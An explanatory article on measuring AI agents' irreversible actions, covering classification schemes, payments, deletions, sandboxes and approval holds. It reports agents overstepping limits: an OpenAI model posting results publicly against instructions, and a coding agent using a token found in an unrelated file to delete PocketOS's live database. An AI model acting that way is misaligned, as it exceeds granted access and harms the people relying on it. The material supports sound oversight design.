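# Counting the irreversible actions of deployed AI agents as a measure of how deeply they are integrated

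## What agents do, and why count the actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, with tools that let it act as well as answer. Depending on the tools, it can search a database, send messages, move money, delete files or change the settings of a running computer system. Some of these actions cannot be undone. One proposal for tracking the use of agents is to treat the number of irreversible actions, or their share of all the actions an agent takes, as a sign of how deeply the agent is integrated into an organisation's work.

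### How an agent acts

A language model without tools can only produce text, so its user has to carry out the steps it suggests. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, complains that users waste time opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email themselves. They do, but this also means that a person handles every step before it takes effect, which using an agent no longer guarantees.

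Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent handles a complaint about a double charge. The agent reads the order, issues a refund, emails the customer and deletes the duplicate record that caused the error. The shop's developers have given it four tools and written a short specification of each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model receives these specifications but not the tools' code.

The work then proceeds in a loop, which *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes step by step. The shop's software sends the model the complaint and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. So far nothing has happened outside the conversation. The software runs the lookup and sends the result back, along with the conversation up to that point. The model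 now has two records and two payments in its input, and it requests a refund. The software issues the refund and returns a confirmation. The email and the deletion follow in the same way. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool request, normally its final answer, though it may also refuse to continue or reach a length limit. Each tool request is known as a tool call, and the double-charge case takes four.

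Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Every action passes through ordinary software that can log it, hold it for approval or refuse it, which makes actions easier to count. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where the model may make several calls before the developer's software receives any record of them. A single call, such as a command to a computer's operating system, can also delete one file or ten thousand. And the log holds only the request and the tool's reply, which for the email may be just a confirmation that it was sent. The log doesn't show whether the customer read it or what she did next.

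Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Programs called MCP servers each give any compatible agent access to a capability, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares MCP to a universal plug in *How are AI Agents used?* (2026).

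In the full study behind that article, AISI sorts tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The shop's order lookup is a perception tool and its other three are action tools, so the search for irreversible actions can start with those three.

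How many of the three belong in the count depends on more than the agent's model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. The environment can determine whether deleting the duplicate record is irreversible. In a test copy of the shop's database, the deletion doesn't affect any real data. In the live database, the shop can restore the record only if it keeps backups. The model and its tool call are the same in each case. A count of irreversible actions therefore describes a deployment, including its backups, and the same model can produce quite different counts in two different shops.

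Permissions are easy to confuse with reversibility, but they are separate. Users of Claude's own applications can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so an agent might read a calendar without asking but need approval to send an invitation. Approval catches some mistakes in advance but does not undo the ones it misses, such as a refund that a manager approves for the wrong customer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from the observation that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

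### Mistakes and second tries

Irreversible actions are worth counting because people correct mistakes by noticing them and trying again. People cannot correct the effects of an irreversible action this way.

Suppose the shop's agent has misread the complaint and opened the wrong order. If it has only read the order, it can open the right one and lose a second or two. If it has refunded the wrong sum, the shop can try to collect the difference, with some awkwardness and perhaps a fee. If it has emailed one customer another customer's home address, the shop can apologise but can't make the recipient forget the address.

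*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats this more formally by splitting an agent's situation into two layers. The first is what the agent has read and concluded so far, which is only data, so software can always roll it back by cutting the conversation off at an earlier point. The second is the state of the outside world, which can be only partly rolled back. A better planner or a more capable model makes no difference to an email that has arrived or a payment that has settled. The paper concludes that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is closer to a clarification than to a discovery, but it is useful in practice. Improving the model cannot reduce the resulting loss, whereas changing the tools can, for instance by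 adding a cancellation function or by moving the irreversible steps to the end of a job.

Switching the model off does not help either, because it stops future calls but does not undo completed ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small case. As part of an open contest, one of the company's models posted on a public website an improved method for training a small language model, although its instructions were to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but this did not undo its effects, because other contestants had already seen it and used the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. Nobody was harmed, and the contest arguably gained.

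The example also shows that an action can be irreversible without being harmful, as most emails are. Conversely, Waghmare and Sufi note that an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm before the compensation arrives, and they do not treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity. The shop cannot repair an irreversible mistake, but it can still fix the agent before the next customer writes in.

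People who think about advanced AI disagree about whether humanity will get second tries at making it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that humanity must get alignment, the task of giving an AI acceptable goals, right on the "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system, because failure would kill everyone. He grants that people can work out very difficult things when they get many tries, and that weaker systems yield information beforehand, but he doubts that the information will be enough, since many of the problems would first appear in systems already strong enough to be lethal. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of company policy from March 2025, instead describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, as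 one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and holds that people learn from deploying each system how to make the next one safe. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the statement, arguing that it tips the company towards releasing models unless the evidence of immediate danger is incontrovertible. The main disagreement is over whether the failures of today's systems resemble those of later ones closely enough to learn from. A count of irreversible actions cannot settle that, because people can often try again after an irreversible action, as when the shop's agent sends thousands of emails that cannot be unsent and the shop can still improve how the next ones are written.

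### The proposal

An organisation that follows the proposal logs every action its agent takes and labels those that nobody on its side can undo. The organisation, or an outsider such as a regulator, then treats the number of labelled actions, or their share of all actions, as a sign of how deeply the agent is integrated.

As a working definition, an action is irreversible when the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, can neither restore what the action changed nor acceptably compensate for it with the means at hand. The irreversible share is the number of irreversible actions divided by the total number of actions. In the double-charge case, the shop is the principal and the agent makes four tool calls. If the shop keeps backups and has a workable way to recover a mistaken refund, only the email is irreversible and the share is one in four. If the shop stops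 keeping backups, the deletion also becomes irreversible and the share doubles to two in four, even though the agent is no more deeply integrated than before.

Labelling also takes judgement, and careful people disagree about cases that look easy. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as an action that can be compensated for, because a correction can follow it, while Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least recoverable class. Having another AI model do the labelling doesn't remove the difficulty. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for stopping risky tool calls, includes for comparison a prompt for a model to label a call "reversible" or "irreversible". The prompt includes the agent's field of business, the tool's name and its arguments, but has no place to state whether a backup exists, which determines whether a deleted record can be recovered.

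The count of irreversible actions might track integration because organisations presumably like to try new things where mistakes do little harm. In its first month, the shop might let the agent draft refunds and emails for a clerk to check and send. If that goes well, the shop lets the agent send them itself, and the count rises from zero. On this account, the count rises with the shop's trust in the agent, which grows as the agent takes on a larger role in the business. The hypothesis is reasonable, but an agent that sends out an unimportant newsletter could also run up a large count.

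Part of the difficulty is that integration depth has three senses. It can mean what the agent may change. In this sense, an agent with access to the shop's payments is more deeply integrated than one that can only read orders. It can also mean what depends on the agent, such as whether refunds stop when it goes offline. Or it can mean what remains after the shop withdraws the agent, such as the money it has paid out, the promises it has made to customers and the records it has deleted. An irreversible action is relevant to what remains, and it shows that the agent had the access it needed. It does not directly show whether the shop could manage without the agent.

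### What exists already

No standard metric of this kind exists. Published studies measure parts of it, and most focus more on the tools available to agents than on what agents do with them.

AISI's study tracks how often developers download 177,436 tools published on public MCP servers, and finds that action tools now account for most of the downloads. This helps show what agents may change, but not whether the changes can be undone. Editing a file counts as an action, for example, even though an earlier copy may be easy to restore. Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by how far someone can recover from their effects, but they caution that the resulting counts are draft judgements, not rates of irreversible behaviour in deployment. The closest published formula is the "reversibility ratio" of Zhai and colleagues, which is the fraction of a task's available tools that either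 change nothing or allow an exact undo. The ratio depends only on the list of tools, so two shops with the same four tools and the same backups get the same ratio, even if one deletes a record every minute and the other once a year.

The main source on what agents do in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses close to a million tool calls by the company's customers and classes 0.8% of actions as apparently irreversible. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This makes the single tool call a natural unit to count, but the researchers see each call in isolation. They have no reliable way to link a customer's separate calls into a session, let alone to find out how much that customer's business relies on the agent, and they describe the infrastructure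 for measuring agents in the real world as "still nascent".

Other work uses similar labels to decide when an agent should stop and ask. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developer attach hints that the tool only reads or that it may destroy something, and the MCP blog explained in March 2026 how an application might approve a read-only tool automatically but ask for confirmation before a destructive one. These hints are close to the label the proposal needs, but destructive actions are not always irreversible, or irreversible ones destructive. For example, the shop's email destroys nothing but can't be recalled, and a deleted record can be restored if there is a good backup. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes a way to govern military AI agents, keeps a running total. It scores every tool call from 0, for actions such as a read-only database query, to 1, for actions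 such as transmitting authority to release a weapon. Once the total reaches a set limit, a human has to authorise the agent again. This "irreversibility budget" requires nearly the same bookkeeping as the proposal, but its purpose is to limit the agent rather than to measure how far an organisation has come to rely on it.

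## When an agent's action counts as irreversible

Counting irreversible actions requires a rule for which actions qualify, and two papers from 2026 propose one. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and judge each action from the position of whoever would have to repair it. The two schemes give the same result for many actions but differ on some very common ones, including email.

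### Four classes

Zhai and colleagues were addressing the problem of a user changing her instructions while the agent is partway through a job. In their notation, W is the state of the world outside the agent, exec(a) is the effect of action a on W, and id is no change. The symbol ∘ means that the action on its left follows the action on its right.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not modify W; formally, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a) | Reading a file |
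| Reversible (R) | There is an action a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action comp(a) leaves W in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data without a backup |

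Their Proposition 1 gives the cost of each class of action when new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done. Suppose the online shop's agent has dealt with the double charge by looking up the order, refunding one payment, emailing the customer and deleting the duplicate record. The owner then points out that the customer had placed two separate orders, so both charges were correct.

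The lookup changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo. If the shop has a backup, it can restore the deleted record exactly, usually with little effort. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible and the owner cannot get everything she now wants. The email cannot be exactly undone. The shop can send a correction, but no algorithm can avoid some loss once the email has gone. The refund is harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, but the shop may be able to charge the customer again, which would make the refund compensable.

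The formulas do not quite match the words beside them. In the usual mathematical sense, an action is idempotent when doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file is idempotent, but so are setting a flag to "on" and deleting a record, which both change the world the first time. Software that applied the formula alone would therefore put permanently deleting a record in the class of actions that take no effort to undo. The class needs the verbal condition that the action leaves W unchanged, which in the same notation would be exec(a) ≡ id. The proof of Proposition 1 relies on the verbal condition, so the mismatch does not affect it.

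The formula for reversible actions is stricter than the examples. Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as a pair that cancels out. This works if the flag was off to begin with, but if it was already on, unsetting it leaves it off instead of restoring the starting state. An action has an exact inverse only if it never takes two different starting states to the same result. Setting a flag fails this test, and so does overwriting a customer's address, because every possible old address is replaced by the same new one. Software can undo these actions if it records the old value before acting. So reversibility usually depends on both the action and a record of what came before it.

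An action counts as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive, but the paper sets no threshold for this. Strictly, Proposition 1 is too strong for these actions, because a user willing to pay could still get what she wants.

Whether an action is compensable also depends on the user's new instructions, because the compensation has to be acceptable under them. Suppose an agent emails guests the wrong time for a meeting. A correction is enough if the user wants them to arrive on time, but not if she now wants nobody to know about the meeting. The scheme assigns each action its class in advance, but in cases like this one the class depends on what the user later asks for.

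### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi define their classes by what the principal, such as the shop, can restore or compensate for. They suggest a rule for each class about when the agent should ask first.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within stated limits | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal has a record of the prior state and can write it back, and nobody outside has observed the change | Act, then notify |
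| R2, compensable | The principal knows of a follow-up step that leads to an acceptable substitute for the old state, and can tell in advance the most it will cost | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Getting the old state back takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask each time |
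| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the prior state must exist, in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. The principal must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

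An action can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose the shop's agent overwrites a customer's address with the wrong one. The shop's audit log may contain the old address, so there is a record of it. But if only the shop's software supplier can edit the live customer table, the shop cannot restore the address itself. And if a courier has already taken a parcel to the wrong house, correcting the database does not bring the parcel back.

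The class describes what a call does when it succeeds as requested, so it does not cover tool malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one decides its class. A call that the software does not recognise gets R4. An organisation can lower a call's class by arranging for a copy of the prior state, but it has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. The copy only covers what was copied, so if a call changes a private file and also triggers a payment, a copy of the file does not make the payment restorable.

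A call's rating can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Once an agent has read data, the software that Waghmare and Sufi tested raises the rating to R4 for any later call that could send information out, unless every destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the request can carry data to whoever runs the site, and this risk would be missed if the call were rated in isolation.

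The two scales roughly correspond, with R0 to R2 matching idempotent, reversible and compensable, and R3 and R4 dividing most of what remains. R4 fits the working definition of an irreversible action as worded. R3 fits only sometimes, depending on the means the principal has at hand. The shop has a means at hand if its supplier reliably restores a deleted table whenever the shop phones, even though the shop cannot restore it itself, but not if the supplier helps only when it feels like it.

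Earlier work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, used a simpler definition in which an action is reversible if the agent can still get back to the states it could reach before. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy to return the agent to its starting state, and stop the agent before it enters a state from which this policy probably could not return it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (revised in 2019), Krakovna and colleagues penalise an agent for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

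This definition is clear in a simulated room, where the state is a complete list of where everything is. It is much harder to use in the shop, because a complete description would have to include what each customer has read and remembers. It also covers what the agent could do to return to the earlier state, while the shop needs to know what its own staff could do. The newer schemes replace the complete description with a search for a particular way to recover, which someone can check.

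### Messages

Deleting a sent message removes the stored text but not what the recipient has learned from it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assign R4 to any intended delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An email counts once it reaches a customer's inbox, even if the customer hasn't opened it. A message between two of the shop's employees can get a lower class because it reaches no outsider, although the recipient will remember it just as well.

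Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because they consider whether the user ends up in an acceptable position, and after an email with the wrong delivery date she usually does. Waghmare and Sufi consider whether anyone can take the information back, which is impossible once the email is sent. Both approaches are reasonable, and which one fits better depends on the email's content. A second email repairs nearly all of the damage if the shop's agent tells a customer that her parcel will come on Tuesday when it will come on Wednesday, but almost none if the agent sends her another customer's home address.

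Waghmare and Sufi's rule is easier to use in a count because nobody has to read each message and estimate what a correction would achieve. It is also the rule that counts the email in the double-charge case as irreversible. But it gives a thank-you note the same label as a leaked medical record.

Their rule also has a boundary that is hard to draw. Suppose an agent moves a meeting with a supplier, and the calendar program automatically emails the supplier the new time. Waghmare and Sufi treat this notification as incidental and class the action by whether the calendar entry can be restored. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would assign a higher class, and that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. For now, telling the supplier the new time may be classed R1 if the agent uses its calendar tool, but is classed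 R4 if it uses its email tool.

A sender can still withdraw a message before it is delivered. An email program's "undo send" button, for example, works by holding the message back for a short time. This delay is an undo window, the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it. For a message, the window closes on delivery, whether or not the sender has noticed a mistake.

### Money

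Paying money is easier to undo than disclosing information, because paying the same amount back can leave both sides roughly where they started. Who can make that repayment happen depends on the method of payment and on whether the principal sent or received the money.

A seller can often cancel a card payment before it completes, or refund it afterwards. If the seller refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge through the bank that issued the card. A company therefore has some recourse if its agent buys the wrong printer on a company card. But if a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the dispute process does not help the shop much, because it exists to return money to cardholders. The shop has to ask the customer to pay again and hope that she agrees.

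A bank transfer is harder for the payer to reverse, because the bank sent the money on the payer's instructions. If the money has reached the wrong account, the payer's bank can generally ask for it back but cannot take it. Whether the payer recovers it depends on the recipient's consent, or on the country's and payment scheme's rules for fraud and error.

No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer on a public network such as Bitcoin. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, only the person who controls the receiving address can send the money back. If that person is a regular supplier, the payer can probably get the money back by emailing her, but with an otherwise identical transfer the payer may have no idea who the recipient is.

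Under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, a purchase with a known cancellation fee fits R2, a mistaken bank transfer that needs the other bank's help fits R3, and a confirmed cryptocurrency payment to a stranger fits R4. A payment's class can also change over time. Card networks and bank payment schemes set deadlines for claims that vary by scheme and reason for the claim, so a purchase that is compensable today may be irreversible after the deadline. A useful label for a payment would therefore include the method, the recipient and the deadline for recovery, none of which is given by a tool name such as "send payment".

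Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund function is not enough to show that a payment is compensable, because R2 requires a cost that is bounded and knowable. For example, an agent that has changed euros into dollars can change them back, but the loss depends on the exchange rate at the time, which nobody knows in advance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, a currency conversion tool was one of only two he left unrated, because he lacked evidence about how it works.

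### Deleted data

Much of the deletion in software is soft deletion, which hides data at once and erases it later. Railway, which hosts programs and databases for other companies, waits 48 hours before deleting a customer's project, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab describes this delay as part of a general design in which destructive steps are slow and recovery is fast. Soft deletion meets the requirements for a record and for the power to restore it until the delay ends, after which it is the same as ordinary deletion.

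An undo window covers only the operations that trigger it. In May 2026 a Railway customer accidentally replaced the storage volume (the virtual disk that holds the data) of a live database. The customer asked in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) whether Railway had any backups. According to the reply, a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours through a link that Railway emails to the customer, but the reply offered no such option for a wiped volume. Someone who has lost data may not see a difference between wiping and deleting.

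Versioned storage keeps earlier versions of data when it changes. The equivalent for a database is point-in-time recovery, which lets the owner return the database to a chosen earlier moment. This is better than a single backup, but the history can also be lost. According to Railway's documentation page *Point in time recovery*, switching the feature off for a database on a single server also deletes the stored history, unless the customer edits the change during review to keep it.

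An agent told to cut storage costs might well switch the feature off and approve the change. It would delete no customer records and would seem to have changed only a setting. But every earlier change that the shop could have reversed only through that history would become irreversible at that moment. A count that labels each call only when it happens would still list those earlier changes as reversible.

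Backups can also exist but contain nothing useful. In mycal2's Railway support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer repeatedly tried to restore a database and kept getting an empty one. Railway eventually found that the records had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was empty. Its staff reconstructed the records from the deleted data itself. Beforehand, the customer could see a list of backups and would have had good reason to label the deletion reversible.

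An undo window or a backup helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the good copy disappears. Most people notice within minutes that a whole database is missing, but may take months to notice that one column contains the wrong values. Overwriting the column can therefore be harder to reverse in practice than deleting the database, even with the same backups.

A deletion is most clearly irreversible when it destroys the only copy. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Whether that deletion was irreversible depends partly on what else survives. If the raw footage still exists, the editors could cut the season again with months of work, and someone would have to decide whether that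 is too much work for the deletion to count as reversible. If the footage is also gone, the deletion is irreversible.

### Running systems

Changes to a running system are difficult to label because the system keeps working, or failing, until somebody reverses them.

Deploying new code is among the easier changes to reverse, as long as the organisation has kept the previous version and engineers can put it back. But this doesn't undo what the new code did while it was live. If it charged every customer twice for an hour, those charges remain. Since the least recoverable effect determines the class, a deployment can be anything from R1 to R4, depending on what the code does while it is live. That is hard to know in advance, especially if the code contains a mistake.

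A schema change alters the structure of a database, meaning its tables and columns. Adding an empty column is easy to reverse by removing it, but if a column containing data is removed, adding it again does not restore the data. Waghmare and Sufi rate even creating a table as R2, not R1, because removing the table can leave a small trace in the database. Once staff have started to enter orders in the new table, removing it also destroys their work. Reversing a code change can also require reversing a schema change, if the old version of the program cannot read the new structure.

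Waghmare and Sufi place changes to credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in R3, although revoking a credential seems compensable because an administrator can issue a new one. The classification makes sense if the shop's agent revokes the key the website uses to take payments. A new key may take only a minute to create, but the website cannot take payments until somebody installs it, and customers who gave up in the meantime may not return. Revoking a key that only an abandoned test program used is also R3, although nobody would notice its absence. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines actions whose recovery needs a human with whole categories, such as access and availability, regardless of what recovery would take.

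Revoking a leaked key is only a partial repair, because it stops an outsider from using the key again but does nothing about the records the outsider has already read.

### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion in April 2026 shows how much these labels depend on who tries to recover the data, and when. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, and it kept its database with Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

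Jer Crane, the company's founder, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed the holder to delete live data. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

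The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one would not change the label even if it were accurate. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by what happens when it succeeds as requested, and the agent requested the deletion of a specific volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

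Crane published his account the following day, when the situation looked very bad. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place as the volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payments company, was still charging some newer customers who no longer had an account with PocketOS. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

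Reports differ on whether the data was fully recovered. Techzine wrote that the data from the past few months could not be. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a later post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), dates the announcement to the Sunday, two days after the deletion. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said publicly that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data".

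The later accounts are the better evidence. Techzine's article does not mention Railway's recovery, and it describes the same situation as Crane's first post. Crane had also been criticising Railway in public and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. So it was Railway that recovered the data, not PocketOS. The evidence that the recovery was complete is mainly Railway's own statement, though Crane does not seem to have disputed it.

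Abdelwahab does not say outright which copy of the data Railway used. He explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of events such as a fire or a hardware failure, and that the agent's call had made the backups in the customer's control panel look unavailable.

Abdelwahab's post contains two statements that seem to contradict each other. He writes that a deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, ran immediately "with no way to undo it", and he also writes that Railway recovered the database. Both are true if the first is about Railway's customers and the second is about Railway. Waghmare and Sufi's criteria produce a different class for each position:

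| Position | What was possible | Class |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, when the agent made the call | No undo through the API | R4 |
| PocketOS, if someone had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard | Cancel within 48 hours | R1 while the window is open |
| PocketOS, one day later | Restore a three-month-old copy and rebuild the rest by hand | R3 for what other records could replace, R4 for the rest |
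| PocketOS, two days later | Get the data back from Railway | R3 |
| Railway | Restore the data from its own copies | R1 for the stored data alone |

A count needs one label per action, so whoever does the counting has to choose one row. The first row is the strongest candidate because PocketOS was the principal, and when the agent acted, PocketOS could not reverse the deletion itself and had no promise of help from anyone else.

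Railway's copies existed all along, but PocketOS had no right to them, so the label depends on more than what Crane happened to know. Another customer, persone950, asked for an emergency restoration of a deleted database in the support thread *Database Recovery*. Railway's automated support account replied, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." A third customer, docrocket-mad, had accidentally removed a whole group of database tables and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited the PocketOS recovery in asking for the same check of Railway's disaster backups. Yet Railway went to considerable trouble to rebuild mycal2's records. Railway decided in each case whether to help, so its help is a poor basis for planning.

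The other rows are useful for other purposes. An insurer that wants to know what the deletion cost would look at what PocketOS had lost by the end of the weekend, which was far less than Crane feared on the Saturday. Some of the loss was still permanent. The rental firms had already dealt with customers whose bookings they could not see, so outsiders had acted on the changed state and the third condition for exact restoration had failed. Any bookings the firms had entered in the three-month-old copy would also have needed merging with the recovered data, because putting the original database back would have erased them.

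Within days of the deletion, Railway changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait for 48 hours. Crane says he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. If the same agent made the same request now, PocketOS could restore the data itself within two days. If the number of irreversible deletions by agents on Railway fell after April 2026, this change alone could explain the fall, even if agents kept deleting as much as before.

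## Sandboxes and delayed effects: stopping an action before it reaches the world

Railway's 48-hour wait gives a customer time to stop a deletion before it becomes final. Other products go further and keep an agent's work away from the outside world until somebody releases it.

### Inside a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to fix the program that caused its double charges.

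Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, commands in the sandbox can read most of the computer but can write only to the current project's folder. This protects the rest of the computer, but changes to the project's own files take effect immediately. To hold those changes back too, the shop can add an overlay, a separate layer of storage that records the agent's edits and deletions while leaving the original files unchanged.

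The sandbox also has to limit the network. Claude Code's commands reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved sites. Anthropic warns that the limits on files and on the network depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out any secret keys it can read if the network is open, and if it has free access to files, it could change the computer's settings to give itself a network connection.

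Some of the agent's requests may need a password or key. Anthropic recommends leaving the key with the proxy, which adds it to approved requests so that the agent never sees it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a powerful token it had found in an unrelated file, and this arrangement would have kept the token out of that file. Requests made with a hidden key still have real effects, though. If the proxy adds the shop's live payment key to a refund request, the customer gets real money. To rehearse a refund, the shop needs a separate key that works only on a practice version of the payment service.

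When the agent finishes, the overlay contains everything it changed. Someone at the shop can inspect the changes, then apply them to the real files or discard them. Until someone applies them, even deleting the whole project is trivial to reverse.

### Branches, drafts, holds and merges

A database branch protects records the way an overlay protects files. The database host Neon explains in *Branching* that a branch starts with all the data of the original but stores only the changes made to it, which don't affect the original. The shop's agent could delete duplicate orders on a branch, and a clerk could check that it deleted the right ones. To discard the work, the shop can delete the branch or reset it to match the original.

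Resetting the branch copies data from the original database to the branch and, as Remote OpenClaw's *Neon Postgres Branching* explains, does not merge the two. So once the clerk approves the deletion, the shop runs it again on the live database. Only this second run can destroy real records, and it may delete new orders that the clerk never saw.

An agent can draft an email and leave a person to send it. Automated systems can instead use an outbox, a queue of finished messages that a separate program sends after a check or a delay.

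The email account itself may not enforce the wait. In Google's list of Gmail permissions, the one for managing drafts also allows sending, so a program cannot request access to drafts alone. The shop's developers therefore have to leave the send function out of the agent's tools or make it wait for approval. A product update can also add the ability to send. The technology site 9to5Google reported that Claude, which could draft Gmail messages but not send them, gained the ability to send in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval before sending each email by default, but the owner of a company account can let staff turn this off.

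Card payments have a similar gap between authorisation, which reserves the customer's money, and capture, which takes it. *Place a hold on a payment method*, by the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a hotel that authorises the full price before a guest arrives and captures it at check-in. An agent that takes orders for the shop could likewise authorise each payment and leave the capture to a clerk. For online card payments, the hold usually lasts seven days. If nobody captures the money by then, the customer gets it back.

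Stripe is also testing a setting that captures the money automatically about six hours before the hold expires, unless somebody has cancelled. A forgotten payment then goes through instead of lapsing as it would under the usual setting. Railway's delayed deletions work like the new setting, since the data disappears if nobody objects.

Some payment methods don't support holds, including ACH, a system for bank payments in the United States. A hold can also affect the customer straight away. With the instalment service Afterpay, the customer pays the first instalment at authorisation and gets it back only if the shop never captures the payment. The seller decides when to capture, so a hold gives little protection to a buyer whose agent orders the wrong thing. A seller's choice to capture later may also not apply to orders from agents. According to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*,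 written for users of its online-shop software, orders from AI shopping agents are captured at once unless the seller has also turned on manual capture in Stripe's own dashboard.

Programmers have long held back code changes in much the same way. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it into the main version is called a merge. GitHub lets its own coding agent, Copilot, write to only one branch, a separate line of work within the project. Copilot can open a draft pull request but cannot mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A person must merge the change, and the person who asked Copilot for it cannot approve it.

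By default, GitHub also waits for a person's approval before it runs a project's workflows on Copilot's code. Workflows are automated jobs, such as tests, that may have access to passwords and other secrets. Without this check, new code could affect outside systems before anyone has reviewed it. But a project's administrators can turn the check off with a setting that GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

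All of these methods move the irreversible step to one later point, where someone can check the work first. An email a clerk releases is just as irreversible as one the agent sends, so the benefit depends entirely on the check. Ordinary permission software can only allow or refuse a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes adding other outcomes, such as pausing a request or deferring it until some condition is met.

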